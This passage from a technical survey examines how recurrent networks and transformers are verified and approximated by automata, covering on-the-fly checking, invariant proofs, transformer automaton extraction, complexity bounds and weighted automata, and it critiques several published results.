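To see whether the method finds known faults, Mayr and colleagues trained a network on sessions from an online shop and added sessions that broke two rules, one against buying with an empty cart and the other against making two purchases in a row. The network scored 100% on 16,000 test sessions. The method found violations of both rules, taking 0.7 to 3.9 seconds on average to find the first empty-cart violation, depending on the settings, and 37 to 81 seconds to find the first repeated purchase. Learning a full DFA of the violations took much longer, averaging 103 to 428 seconds, whereas extracting a DFA of the whole network took 8 to 36 seconds. On-the-fly checking had an advantage here because the violations it found were real, not because it was fast.

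The method was fast on the cruise controller, reporting no violation after 0.004 seconds and 669 random strings, or after half a second and 66,847 strings at a stricter setting. But when every query gets the answer no, L* never builds anything beyond the empty DFA, and the method amounts to random testing. Comparing its time with extraction times then mostly shows that running a few hundred strings is quicker than building an automaton.

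The same applies to a network that recognizes TATA boxes, short stretches of DNA that mark where the copying of a gene begins. Mayr and colleagues trained an LSTM on 16,455 human sequences until it classified all of them correctly. The specification required any sequence the network accepts to have more A's and T's than C's and G's in a particular stretch of six letters. Every attempt to extract a DFA from the network timed out, but on-the-fly checking took about 14 minutes and found no violation in up to 105,967 strings. The strings were random sequences of 50 letters, and about 66% of such sequences lack the required majority of A's and T's, so the test had many chances to find a violation. However, the result covers only random DNA, which differs from real sequences near the start of a gene, and a network that rejected all random DNA would also have passed.

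### What a clean verdict is worth

In all three procedures, a violation confirmed on the network is certain, but a verdict of "no violation" means only that violations are probably rare among strings from the distribution used in the test. On-the-fly checking improves the evidence for violations, but Mayr and colleagues prove that when it finds none, it gives the same probabilistic assurance as extracting an automaton first.

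One of their experiments gave different verdicts on the same network. They trained a network on balanced strings with two kinds of bracket, reached 99.6% accuracy, and checked five times whether it accepted any unbalanced string. With ε and δ at 0.005, one run took 122 seconds and found a violation. The reported average implies that the other four ended in about a hundredth of a second each, with no violation. All five results are compatible with a violation rate below 0.5%, but someone who had done only one run would most likely have concluded that the network was fine.

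The distribution can also make a guarantee meaningless. The Hadoop classifier accepts a log if the network gives it a probability above 2 × 10⁻⁷. The probabilities of all ten-message logs add up to 1, so the classifier must accept fewer than 5 million of them. With 29 types of message, there are about 420 trillion such logs, so it accepts at most one in 84 million. Mayr and colleagues also checked whether accepted logs contain at most five messages of two particular types, and found no violation in 8,295 random logs. If those logs had ten messages, like the windows used in training, the classifier almost certainly rejected them all, and any rule about accepted logs would have passed.

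Khmelnitsky and colleagues also check robustness, the requirement that small changes to a string leave the network's answer unchanged. A DFA can describe the neighbourhood of an accepted string, meaning all strings within a given number of changes of it, so the property-directed method applies directly. On networks for two artificial languages, the method took 15.7 seconds on average to declare a network robust around a string. Testing random changes to the string took 24.0 seconds, and testing samples from the neighbourhood's DFA took 32.5 seconds.

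However, their definition of robustness measures harmful strings as a share of all random strings. About 79 million strings lie within five substitutions of a given string of 100 symbols over {a, b}, out of $2^{100}$ strings of that length. For a single string, every network therefore meets the definition at any practical ε, even if it misclassifies all 79 million. A useful guarantee has to come from sampling the string's neighbourhood, as their two purely statistical methods do.

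### Reasoning over the weights

Other methods use the network's weights to prove a property for every input in a given region, without extracting an automaton or sampling strings. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) lists two such families alongside automata-based methods. One computes geometric shapes that enclose all possible values inside the network, and the other reduces the recurrent network to a feed-forward one.

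The direct reduction is unrolling, which makes one copy of the network per time step and connects the copies. The cost of verifying a feed-forward network can grow exponentially with its size, so this works only for short sequences. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid the copies by looking for an invariant, a bound on the state that each further step preserves. Their toy network has one state value,

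$$h_t = \max(0,\; h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0,$$

with inputs between −3 and 3, and the claim is that the value stays below 16 for five steps. The invariant is that $h_t \le 3t$. It holds at the start, and if $h_{t-1} \le 3(t-1)$, one more input can add at most 3. After five steps the value is at most 15, which proves the claim. The verifier only has to examine a single step, however long the sequence is.

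They tested this on six networks that identify which of 20 people is speaking. Each had roughly 220 neurons, but only 2, 4 or 8 units with memory in each recurrent layer. They asked whether changing every input number by up to 0.01 could make the second most likely speaker overtake the first after 2 to 20 steps. They proved that it could not in 1,919 of 2,850 cases, with a median time of about five seconds. The other 931 remained undecided. On a smaller network, the method handled 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

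Properties were harder to prove over longer sequences, because the bounds that Jacoby and colleagues use grow linearly with time even when the state does not. If the toy network kept only half its old value at each step, the state would never reach 6. A bound of the form $ct$ would still need $c$ to be at least 3 to cover the first step, so after 20 steps it would allow values up to 60.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, can prove that some properties hold over an unlimited number of time steps. They showed that a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever, in a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. Each proof took less than 12 seconds. For a controller with a single layer of 32 units, two of the four checks timed out after 10,000 seconds. In a moon-landing task with two layers of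 32 units, their method checked the lander's angle at step ten in under ten minutes, while unrolling took more than two hours for step five and timed out from step six onward.

Methods that approximate the network's functions with straight lines are faster, but their errors accumulate from one step to the next. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case in which the correct label scores at least 0.18 and a rival label at most 0.21. Because these ranges overlap, the verifier can't certify the input, even if the network always gives the right answer. Lin and Hong then split the case in two by whether the input to one early neuron is positive or negative. The correct label's minimum score is now above the rival's maximum in both halves (0.23 against 0.19 and 0.27 against 0.17), so the verifier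 can certify the input. Each further split can double the number of cases, so they split only the neurons that seem to matter most.

These methods have the opposite asymmetry to extraction. Their proofs cover every input in the region, but a failed proof often leaves open whether a violation exists. They have also succeeded only on networks much smaller than the LSTMs in the 138 pairings, which had up to 600 units per layer. Extraction that uses only a network's outputs does not depend on how those units work. The regions also suit speech better than text. A change of 0.01 in every number is a natural disturbance for a speech recording, but the smallest change to a text replaces a whole word, and the new word's vector usually lies far outside such a region.

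## Extracting automata from transformers

L* needs only a network's outputs, so it runs on a transformer unchanged. But most of the methods that worked on recurrent networks also used the state vector, either to form clusters or to find strings on which a proposed automaton was wrong. A transformer instead keeps a record that grows by one key vector and one value vector per layer with every token, so there is no fixed space to divide into cells. The smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, stores 18,432 numbers per token, or about 18 million after 1,000 tokens.

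### A Markov chain too large to build

The record can't grow forever, because a transformer reads at most a fixed number of tokens, its context window. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, use this limit to show that every such model is formally a finite Markov chain. Each string that fits in the window is a state. A transition appends one token, with the probability the model gives it, and drops the oldest token if the window is already full. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K, the number of states is

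$$T + T^2 + \cdots + T^K = \frac{T\,(T^K-1)}{T-1}.$$

A model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, one for each possible input string. Zekri and colleagues computed the whole Markov chain for such a model by running it on all 14 strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 give about $9 \times 10^{4698}$ states, which is far too many to enumerate.

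Nearly all of these strings are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) proposes counting only plausible text, which gives about $T b^{K-1}$ states if b tokens can reasonably follow at each point. Even with b = 2, which is far too low for English, the example above has about $3 \times 10^{305}$ states. Leaving out the gibberish is also risky in a safety check, because attackers often use strings that no ordinary user would type.

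The chain also shows that a useful property needs a horizon, or a stop token that really ends the text. A softmax gives every token a positive probability, so if the model never stops generating and its window keeps sliding, every string that fits in the window will eventually appear with probability 1. The probability of eventually producing a given forbidden sentence is then 1 for good and bad models alike.

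Extraction has to merge strings to produce a model of usable size. L* can do this using only the network's outputs, but without a state vector it is harder to know where to look for counterexamples.

### A recurrent network as go-between

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracted a DFA from the recurrent network. They used BERT-type transformers, which classify a whole string instead of predicting the next token and let every position attend to both earlier and later positions. A special token at the start of the string gathers information from the rest, and a final linear layer accepts or rejects the string based on that token's last vector.

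The recurrent network learns to classify strings as the transformer does and to finish each string with a state vector close to the special token's vector. It also reuses the transformer's final layer. Zhang, Wei and Sun then apply the 2018 version of the Weiss algorithm to the recurrent network. They acknowledge that the transformer makes no real transitions from state to state, so this network only simulates them. Matching the vectors still helped on the sixth Tomita language, where the final DFA agreed with the transformer on 76% of strings with matching and 51% without it.

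They tested the method on sixteen regular languages. On eight of them, including four of the seven Tomita languages, the transformer made no mistakes and the DFA agreed with it on every string. On three more, the transformer was 92% to 98% accurate and the DFA agreed with it on 95% to 99% of strings. The transformer failed to learn the other five, with an accuracy of about 50% on data in which half the strings belonged to the language. For all of these except Parity, which had a much stranger result, the DFA agreed with the transformer on 69% to 76% of strings.

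When the transformer learned a language poorly, the extracted automata were large, with around 30 states where fewer than 10 would be enough. One of these languages consists of the binary numbers divisible by three. A DFA for it needs only three states, one for each remainder, because reading another digit d turns the remainder r into the remainder of 2r + d. Zhang, Wei and Sun take the extra states as evidence that the transformer memorized particular strings instead of learning the rule. That may be right, but L* queried the recurrent network, which agreed with the transformer on only 65% of strings for this language, so many of the extra states could reflect irregularities in the recurrent network.

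### Taking the state from the last layer

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, consider the intermediate recurrent network redundant. They object that the resulting DFA reflects the inner states of that network and not those of the transformer. The objection seems sound, especially since one can run membership queries directly on the transformer. They instead apply the Weiss algorithm to the transformer and use the activations just before the output layer as its state vector. In both kinds of network, a simple final layer turns the state vector into the output.

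If two strings lead a recurrent network to the same state vector, the network will give them the same outputs after any shared continuation. When a transformer produces the same vector for two strings just before its output layer, only their current outputs have to match. For example, in the language where the number of a's must be divisible by three, a and aa are both rejected. A transformer trained only to accept or reject could produce identical vectors for them, because it can look back at all the earlier symbols when the next one arrives. If L* had already separated the two strings, the parallel search would find them in one cell and try to split it, but would fail because their vectors are identical.

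Adriaensen and Maene avoided this problem in their main test by training the transformers to name the target automaton's state after every symbol. They therefore extracted Moore machines, which are DFAs whose states have output labels instead of being marked accepting or rejecting. The state labels also make learning much easier for L*. In the divisible-by-three language, the answers for the empty string, a and aa are 0, 1 and 2, so L* separates all three states at once. Its first proposal is correct after seven queries, whereas with accept-or-reject answers it needed a counterexample.

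Adriaensen and Maene trained three tiny transformers per language, each with one layer and vectors of 16 numbers. The transformers trained on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols, and the test strings had 100 symbols. The languages included Ones (only 1s allowed), First (strings that start with 1), balanced brackets up to a fixed depth, and a walk along a row of squares with a wall at each end. Each extraction was given 30 seconds. The table covers some of these languages and gives averages over the last ten positions of the test strings.

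| Language | Training strings | Transformer accuracy | Agreement of extracted machine with transformer | Target machine recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | all kinds | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 |
| Walk on three squares | all kinds | 0.950 | 0.950 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets to depth two | all kinds | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 |
| First | all kinds | 0.650 | 0.650 | 2 of 3 |
| Parity | all kinds | 0.458 | 0.496 | 2 of 3 |
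| Ones | accepted only | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0 of 3 |
| First | accepted only | 0.417 | 1.000 | 0 of 3 |
| Brackets to depth two | accepted only | 0.000 | 0.621 | 0 of 3 |

Successful extractions took about 0.3 seconds or less. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method recovers the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. However, the row for the walk on three squares shows a problem for verification. The extraction recovered the target machine all three times, so its agreement with the transformer equals the transformer's accuracy, and every mistake the transformer makes on long strings is a disagreement with the extracted machine. The search never finds these mistakes because it covers mostly short strings, on which the transformer is right.

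Checking only the final ten positions can also miss errors earlier in a string. On brackets nested up to depth two, the transformers made no errors at the end of the test strings, but they made their first mistake after about 45 symbols on average.

The most useful results come from the transformers trained only on accepted strings. The target machine for Ones has a garbage state, which it enters at the first 0 and never leaves. Strings of 1s never reach this state, and a transformer trained only on them had an accuracy of 0 on the test strings. The extracted machine agreed perfectly with the transformer, and was the target machine without the garbage state. The extraction had correctly shown that the transformer learned a different rule from the intended one. Sequence accuracy, a common score, can miss this kind of error. It counts a string as rejected as soon as the transformer marks one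 symbol as invalid, regardless of later outputs, so a transformer can get a perfect score without having learned that the garbage state is permanent.

The method reached its limits on brackets nested up to two deep. When the transformer was trained only on accepted strings, all three extractions ran out of time, and the automata they returned agreed with it at only 62% of positions.

### High agreement on Parity

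Parity, the language of binary strings with an odd number of 1s, has a two-state DFA and is easy for a recurrent network. David Chiang and Peter Cholak proved that a transformer with ordinary soft attention can express it too, but in experiments transformers usually fail to learn it in a way that generalizes to longer strings than those in training.

One explanation is that transformers learn shortcuts instead of following an automaton symbol by symbol. Bingbin Liu and colleagues studied such shortcuts in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, and *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites their result that a transformer whose depth grows with log N can simulate a finite automaton on strings of length N. This works because each symbol acts as a function from states to states, and functions can be combined in any grouping. For Parity, a 1 swaps the two states and a 0 leaves them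 alone. On 1011, one layer can combine the symbols in pairs, so that 10 becomes "swap" and 11 becomes "leave alone". The next layer combines these into "swap", which means the number of 1s is odd. Eight symbols need three such rounds and a thousand need ten. Such a transformer gives the right answers, but its early layers contain summaries of blocks of symbols, not the automaton's state after each symbol.

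Other shortcuts work only on strings like those seen in training. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument by Liu and colleagues that transformers trained on Parity count the 1s and then check whether the total is odd, which fails for counts that never occurred in training. This only partly fits Adriaensen and Maene's results. Their transformers had seen at most 32 ones in a training string, and a test string of 100 symbols usually has more. But on average the first mistake came after about 17 symbols, when the count was still well within the range seen in training.

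The transformers' accuracy on the last ten positions was 0.458, about what guessing would give. Two of the three extractions nevertheless returned the correct Parity machine, because the transformers got short strings right. On long strings, these two machines disagree with their transformers wherever the transformers are wrong, which is about half the time. The third extraction timed out and returned a large machine. Average agreement with the transformers was 0.458 for the correct Parity machine and 0.496 for the extracted machines, and the whole difference comes from the third extraction. Its large machine was a better model of its transformer than the correct Parity machine would have been, with agreement about 11 percentage points higher.

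In the study by Zhang, Wei and Sun, the transformer also failed to learn Parity, with an accuracy of 50.13%. The recurrent network agreed with the transformer on only 49.94% of the strings, so it was useless as an imitation. Yet the DFA extracted from the recurrent network agreed with the transformer on 99.63% of them.

These numbers imply that the DFA was a very poor copy of the recurrent network. The recurrent network differs from the transformer on 50.06% of strings and the DFA differs from it on only 0.37%, so the DFA and the recurrent network must differ on at least

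$$50.06\% - 0.37\% = 49.69\%$$

of strings. Both steps of the method failed, but the end result matched the transformer almost perfectly.

Most likely, the transformer gives nearly every string the same label, and L* stopped early with a one-state DFA that happens to give that label too. A transformer that always rejects would score about 50% on balanced data, and a DFA that always rejects would match it on every string. This is a guess, because Zhang, Wei and Sun don't report how often the transformer accepts. It also leaves something unexplained, since a constant answer is the easiest thing for a recurrent network to imitate. The table may contain a misprint.

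If the guess is right, the one-state DFA faithfully models a useless transformer, and its fidelity of 0.9963 is accurate but isn't evidence that the method can extract anything. A one-state DFA can always agree with a network on at least half the strings, and on 75% if the network accepts 75% of them. Balancing the test data doesn't fix this, because it balances the language's labels, not the transformer's. The 69% to 76% agreement on the other four failed languages has the same weakness. Reporting how often the transformer accepts would settle each case.

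### The TAYSIR competition

A black-box method does not require choosing an internal vector. Such a method won TAYSIR, a 2023 competition in replacing trained networks with simpler models. One track had 11 networks that accept or reject strings, and the other had 10 language models (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *TAYSIR Competition*). Half of a submission's score depended on its error relative to the original network, and the other half on its memory use and computing time. More than 40 teams registered, and seven submitted models.

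Only two of the 21 networks were transformers. For the first track, Eyraud and colleagues chose the transformers that needed the least computation among those with an error rate under 2%, so the one in that track had a single layer and vectors of 12 numbers. The other, a language model, was larger, with eight layers and vectors of 256 numbers, but its alphabet had only 33 symbols.

The winning entry, *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023), used L* and a related algorithm that adds one state per round and is easier to stop early. It answered equivalence queries by running test strings, including all the validation strings the organisers supplied. For the accept-or-reject transformer, it extracted a two-state DFA that made no errors on the hidden test set, and the next two teams also had no errors. This is a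 good result, but with an alphabet of 64 symbols, the DFA could still disagree with the transformer in rare cases that the test set missed.

Language models return probabilities, but L* requires a finite set of outputs. Muškardin and colleagues sorted the outputs on the validation strings, divided them into groups of equal size, and replaced each output with the average of the nearest group. For instance, outputs of 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02 could all become 0.015. The extracted model is a Moore machine whose labels are these averages. For the transformer, they used 20 groups and stopped after 200 rounds of learning. The resulting machine had 1,412 states, making it the largest of their ten models on this track.

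On the transformer task, the best submission's mean squared error was about 28% lower than that of the organisers' baseline, a weighted automaton obtained by spectral extraction. On every other language-model task, the best submission reduced the baseline's error by at least 69%. For an LSTM trained on the same data as the transformer, the winners' 123-state machine removed nearly all of the error. This suggests that transformers may be harder to approximate with small machines, but the comparison was not controlled. The transformer predicted the next symbol correctly 45% of the time and the LSTM only 25%, so the transformer may have learned more for a small machine to reproduce. Mean squared error also depends mainly on the strings with the largest absolute errors, so it is a poor guide to accuracy on rare strings.

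Black-box learning does not prevent state explosion either. For one of the recurrent networks in the competition, the winners' DFA grew to 7,708 states and still misclassified 7.5% of the test strings. Garat, Iturbide and colleagues, who came second on the language-model track, also used query learning to learn both DFAs and PDFAs.

### Larger and decoder-only models

Today's language models are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the earlier ones. Learning a PDFA from one by queries would require a column for every token in the vocabulary. In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) made this manageable for a pre-trained GPT-2 by restricting what it can generate. A guiding automaton allows only certain phrases at each point, and a sampling rule keeps only the two most likely of those. One guide starts with "The man was trained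 in" or "The woman was trained in" and continues with one of ten fields, such as medicine or art. L*-style learning then produces a PDFA for GPT-2 combined with the guide and the sampling rule.

The results varied considerably with how the software split the text into tokens. For example, "medicine" is a single token with a space in front, but without the space it becomes "med", "ic" and "ine", and its probability is the product of three predictions. So conclusions about such a PDFA have to specify the tokenizer as well as the guide.

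The sampling rule can also change whether the text ends. In an example from Carrasco and colleagues, a small language model starts with b 70% of the time and then stops with probability 0.2 at each step. Two other symbols are more likely than stopping, so keeping only the top two removes the option to stop, and 70% of the sequences never end. Many language models run with similar cut-offs, so it matters whether an extracted model describes the original model before or after the cut-off.

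Zhang, Du and colleagues identified a complete automaton inside a 12-layer decoder-only transformer similar to GPT-2, apparently the largest transformer in which this has been done. They trained it to track a state through a series of changes. In the hardest task, the state is one of 60 rearrangements of five objects, and each input symbol rearranges the objects again. The model first reads all the inputs and then writes the state after each one. To write the next state, it needs only the next input and the state it has just written, so a token in the text supplies the recurrent state that transformers otherwise lack.

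There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of a state and an input, and 60 of them lead to each new state. Zhang, Du and colleagues found that the last layer contributed most to computing the new state, and that 90% of its neurons could each be matched to a single resulting state, meaning that the neuron was active mainly on combinations that lead to that state. The groups of neurons matched to each state distinguished the 60 states almost perfectly. In another test, the researchers divided the inputs into subsets, trained the model on strings that each used only one subset, and tested it on mixtures. The transformer still tracked the state perfectly, but an LSTM did not.

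This is strong evidence that the transformer follows the automaton, but Zhang, Du and colleagues knew the automaton in advance and looked for neurons that fit it. Discovering an unknown automaton is harder, and the same kind of evidence can be misleading in that case.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small decoder-only transformers on output from a hidden Markov model, which is a Markov chain whose states are invisible but emit visible symbols at random. The chain had four states and six symbols. After training, he grouped the activations into four clusters with k-means, counted the moves between clusters, and compared the result with the true transition probabilities. He did the same with an untrained transformer, and with the cluster labels shuffled. He measured the differences by Kullback–Leibler divergence, so lower numbers are better.

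| How well the symbols reveal the hidden state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Poorly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easiest case, the extracted chain looks good, but an untrained transformer gives almost the same chain. Even random weights preserve some information about recent symbols, and here the symbols largely reveal the state. Training clearly improves the extracted chain only in the middle case. In the hardest case, the clusters are no better than shuffled labels, although the transformer's predictions are close to the best possible. When the symbols reveal little about the state, a good predictor has to track the probability of each of the four states, and four clusters can't represent these continuously varying probabilities.

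A transformer can therefore predict well without containing a small chain. An experimenter can also extract a plausible chain from a transformer that has learned nothing. Neither Adriaensen and Maene nor Zhang, Wei and Sun tried their methods on untrained transformers, an easy check that would have strengthened both studies.

### How large an exact automaton can be

Even with better search, the exact automaton may be too large to use. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified transformer in which each position attends only to the single position with the highest score. Every such transformer has an equivalent DFA, but they prove that the smallest equivalent DFA can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. Its size can grow like $2^{2^n}$ while the transformer's size grows only polynomially in n.

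The proof builds transformers that check whether a string lists every binary number of a given length in order. With four digits, the string has to contain the numbers from 0000 to 1111, each followed by a letter and the separator #. At each #, attention finds the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by one. The shortest accepted string has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. With 20 digits it has about 23 million symbols, but the transformer stays small because it has to compare only 20 digits at a time.

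The shortest path from a DFA's start state to an accepting state never visits the same state twice, so a DFA always has more states than its shortest accepted string has symbols. A DFA for the 20-digit language therefore needs more than 23 million states.

To get a second exponential, Bergsträßer and colleagues arrange the blocks in rows, each counting from 0 to $2^n - 1$. Attention can find the most recent block with the same number, which is the one directly above, so the transformer can check that each row follows correctly from the one before. The letters in a row can represent a binary number with $2^n$ digits, and successive rows can count through all such numbers. For n = 10, the shortest accepted string has at least $2^{1024}$ rows, or about $10^{308}$. A recurrent network with fixed precision would need at least $2^n$ bits of state to count that far, so it has to be exponentially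 larger than the transformer.

This difficulty carries over to verification. Checking that a transformer accepts no forbidden string means deciding whether the set of forbidden strings it accepts is empty. Even the simplest version, deciding whether the transformer accepts any string at all, is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. The known algorithms take doubly exponential time. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same strings is just as hard. For DFAs, both questions take polynomial time.

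These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that training produces transformers with such enormous counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode them. They already have one easier class, in which every layer attends only to earlier positions and chooses the earliest one in a tie. For this class, the problem's complexity drops to nondeterministic exponential time, which is still impractical in the worst case.

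The theory is less complete for real transformers, which use softmax attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct these transformers are and cite a first attempt at the question from 2026. They also cite a 2026 proof by Marco Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable for softmax transformers without position information if the numbers can have any finite precision. The result does not apply to fixed precision, which real computers use. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that few works address transformer verification and that general positive results on decidability have yet to be explored. Weighted automata don't remove the problem of size either, since the conversion in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) is also exponential.

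A short program may describe a transformer better than an automaton does. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) translates trained transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to attention, and then simplifies the result. Transformers that work well on inputs longer than those in their training data often turn out to rely on small programs. A person can read such a program even if the equivalent automaton would have billions of states. A computer may still be unable to check it. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a program in a Boolean version of RASP accepts at least one string is also EXPSPACE-complete.

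## Approximating language models by weighted automata and low-rank recurrences

A weighted automaton keeps its memory in a vector of numbers, so it can be much smaller than a DFA that does the same job. Transformers also compute with vectors, so weighted automata seem a natural target for extraction. Two recent papers describe transformers using a vector and one matrix per token to update it. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Smayan Agarwal and colleagues) uses the vector to compute the value of a string, such as its probability. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) uses it to compute logits, the unnormalized log-probabilities that a language model feeds into its softmax.

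### Attention as a running sum

Agarwal and colleagues study a transformer with a single attention layer and no information about positions. At position n, the layer compares the query $q_n$ of the last token with the key $k_i$ of every token so far, and averages the values $v_i$:

$$h_n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\, e^{q_n \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{i=1}^n e^{q_n \cdot k_i}}.$$

The numerator and the denominator each have one term per token, so a recurrent network can build them up as it reads:

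$$N_i = N_{i-1} + v_i\, e^{q_n \cdot k_i}, \qquad D_i = D_{i-1} + e^{q_n \cdot k_i}, \qquad h_n = \frac{N_n}{D_n}.$$

If the values have d components, this takes d + 1 numbers of memory, however long the string is.

The published version stores the logarithm of D and updates the other component with a weighted average. That update already produces N/D, but the output step divides by D again. For two tokens with weights 1 and 3 and values 0 and 1, the correct output is 3/4, but the printed formulas give 3/16. Removing the division in the output step fixes this.

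The query is a bigger problem. Every term contains $q_n$, which belongs to the last token, and the network has to process the earlier tokens before the last one arrives. Suppose the only tokens are a, with value 0, and b, with value 1. When the last token is a, each a gets attention weight 1 and each b gets 3. When the last token is b, each a gets 2 and each b gets 1. After "aab" the output is 1/(2 + 2 + 1) = 0.2. If another a follows, all the weights change and the output is 3/(1 + 1 + 3 + 1) = 0.5. To compute both outputs, the network has to maintain one pair of sums for each query from the start.

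In a single layer without position information, the query depends only on the token, so the construction needs one set of sums per token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, that is about 38 million numbers, as many as the keys and values of 25,000 tokens. Storing 50,000 counts, one for how often each token has occurred, would be enough, because the order of the tokens before the last one doesn't affect this model's prediction. The prediction is the same after "dog bites man today" as after "man bites dog today".

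The construction fails with a second layer. That layer computes its queries from the first layer's averages, which depend on the whole string so far, so there is no longer a finite list of possible queries to prepare sums for. The network would have to keep the full record, as the transformer already does. Adding position information to a single layer keeps the list finite, though very large. With 1,000 positions, it grows from 50,000 possible queries to 50 million.

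### From the recurrence to an automaton

The next step, spectral extraction, computes a weighted automaton from a truncated Hankel matrix. Agarwal and colleagues build the matrix from all prefixes and suffixes of up to θ tokens. Because this requires only the value of each string, one could query the transformer directly and skip the recurrence. The problem with deeper layers therefore doesn't affect this step.

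Even very simple attention has no exact weighted automaton. Suppose that all attention weights are equal and that b again has value 1 and a has value 0, so the output is the fraction of b's in the string. With the prefixes b, ba and baa and the suffixes "nothing", a and aa, the Hankel matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2 & 1/3 \\ 1/2 & 1/3 & 1/4 \\ 1/3 & 1/4 & 1/5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the Hilbert matrix. It has rank 3, and its rank grows by one with every further row and column, so no finite number of states is enough for an exact match. But the singular values are 1.408, 0.122 and 0.003, so a small automaton can come close on these strings.

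It is hard to tell from the paper's theorem how close the approximation is in general. The theorem states that if the finite matrix has rank r and the extraction keeps all r singular values, the automaton is exact on every string of up to θ tokens. This is false without the further condition that larger Hankel matrices have no higher rank. For example, let the alphabet contain only a, let θ = 1, and let the strings with zero, one, two and three a's have the values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1. The matrix uses the first three values and has rank 1. But the extraction also uses the fourth value to work out what reading an a does, and the resulting one-state automaton gives the string "a" the value 0.64 instead of 0.5. The theorem's error bound for inexact cases also fails on this example, because the bound is proportional to the part of the matrix that the extraction discards and is therefore zero when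 nothing is discarded.

The cost would rule out the method even with a corrected theorem. For 50,000 tokens and θ = 3, the number of prefixes is

$$1 + 50{,}000 + 50{,}000^2 + 50{,}000^3 \approx 1.25 \times 10^{14},$$

and the Hankel matrix has the square of that, about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ entries. A computer that filled in a billion entries per second would need about 500 billion years. It would then have to fill in another matrix of the same size for each of the 50,000 tokens. Sampling some of the rows and columns, as Ayache and colleagues did for recurrent networks, makes the computation feasible but gives up the theorem's coverage of all short strings. Agarwal and colleagues are open about this barrier, which they give as the reason that they ran no experiment on a real transformer.

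### A test for whether two distributions match

Their other contribution is an identity tester, a statistical test that could be useful for an automaton from any source. It compares a known distribution Q, given by a weighted automaton without negative weights, with an unknown distribution P that can only be sampled, such as a language model's output. The distance between them is the sum of |P(w) − Q(w)| over all strings w, which is twice the total variation distance. With high probability, the test is supposed to accept if the distance is below ε and reject if it is above ε.

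No test can use a finite number of samples to accept every model within the distance limit and reject every model outside it, because models just inside and just outside the limit produce almost identical samples. A realistic test needs a gap between the distances it must accept and those it must reject.

The algorithm does contain such a gap. It first picks a length θ such that strings longer than θ have total probability below ε/3 under Q, and it rejects P if more than ε/3 of the samples are longer than θ. Otherwise it runs a known test on the short strings. That test accepts if the distance on those strings is below ε/3, rejects if it is above ε, and may accept or reject at distances in between.

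The proof tries to close the gap with an invalid subtraction. It bounds the long strings' contribution to the distance by 2ε/3, then concludes that if the total is below ε, the short strings contribute less than ε/3. This doesn't follow, because the long strings may contribute nothing. For example, let ε = 0.3, let Q be one toss of a fair coin, and let P be one toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The distance is 0.2, all of it from short strings. The test should accept because 0.2 is below ε, but the known test can give either answer between 0.1 and 0.3. The proof has a similar error for distances above ε. It shows that the short strings then contribute more than ε/3, but the known test is sure to reject only above ε.

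A weaker guarantee is easy to get by treating all strings longer than θ as a single outcome and running the known test on the result. Merging these strings never increases the distance between a model and Q, and reduces it by at most 2ε/3. The test therefore accepts every model within ε/3 of Q and rejects every model more than 5ε/3 away.

The formula for θ needs a correction too. For example, an automaton might have a single state and, at each step, add another symbol with probability 0.99 or otherwise stop. For ε = 0.1 the formula gives θ = 1, but 98% of this automaton's strings are longer than that. The correct value is 338. This case is typical of language models, which often write hundreds of tokens before stopping.

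Even with θ as low as 3, a vocabulary of 50,000 requires trillions of samples, because the number needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible short strings. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that any automata-based method for realistic vocabularies will face a similar trade-off between accuracy and the resources required.

### The rank of a table of logits

Golowich and colleagues start from a different table. Each row is a history h, which is some text that the model has read. Each column is a future f together with a token z, and the entry is the logit of z after the model has read h followed by f. They subtract the average over the vocabulary Σ, so the entry is

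$$L(z \mid hf) = \log P(z \mid hf) - \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z'} \log P(z' \mid hf).$$

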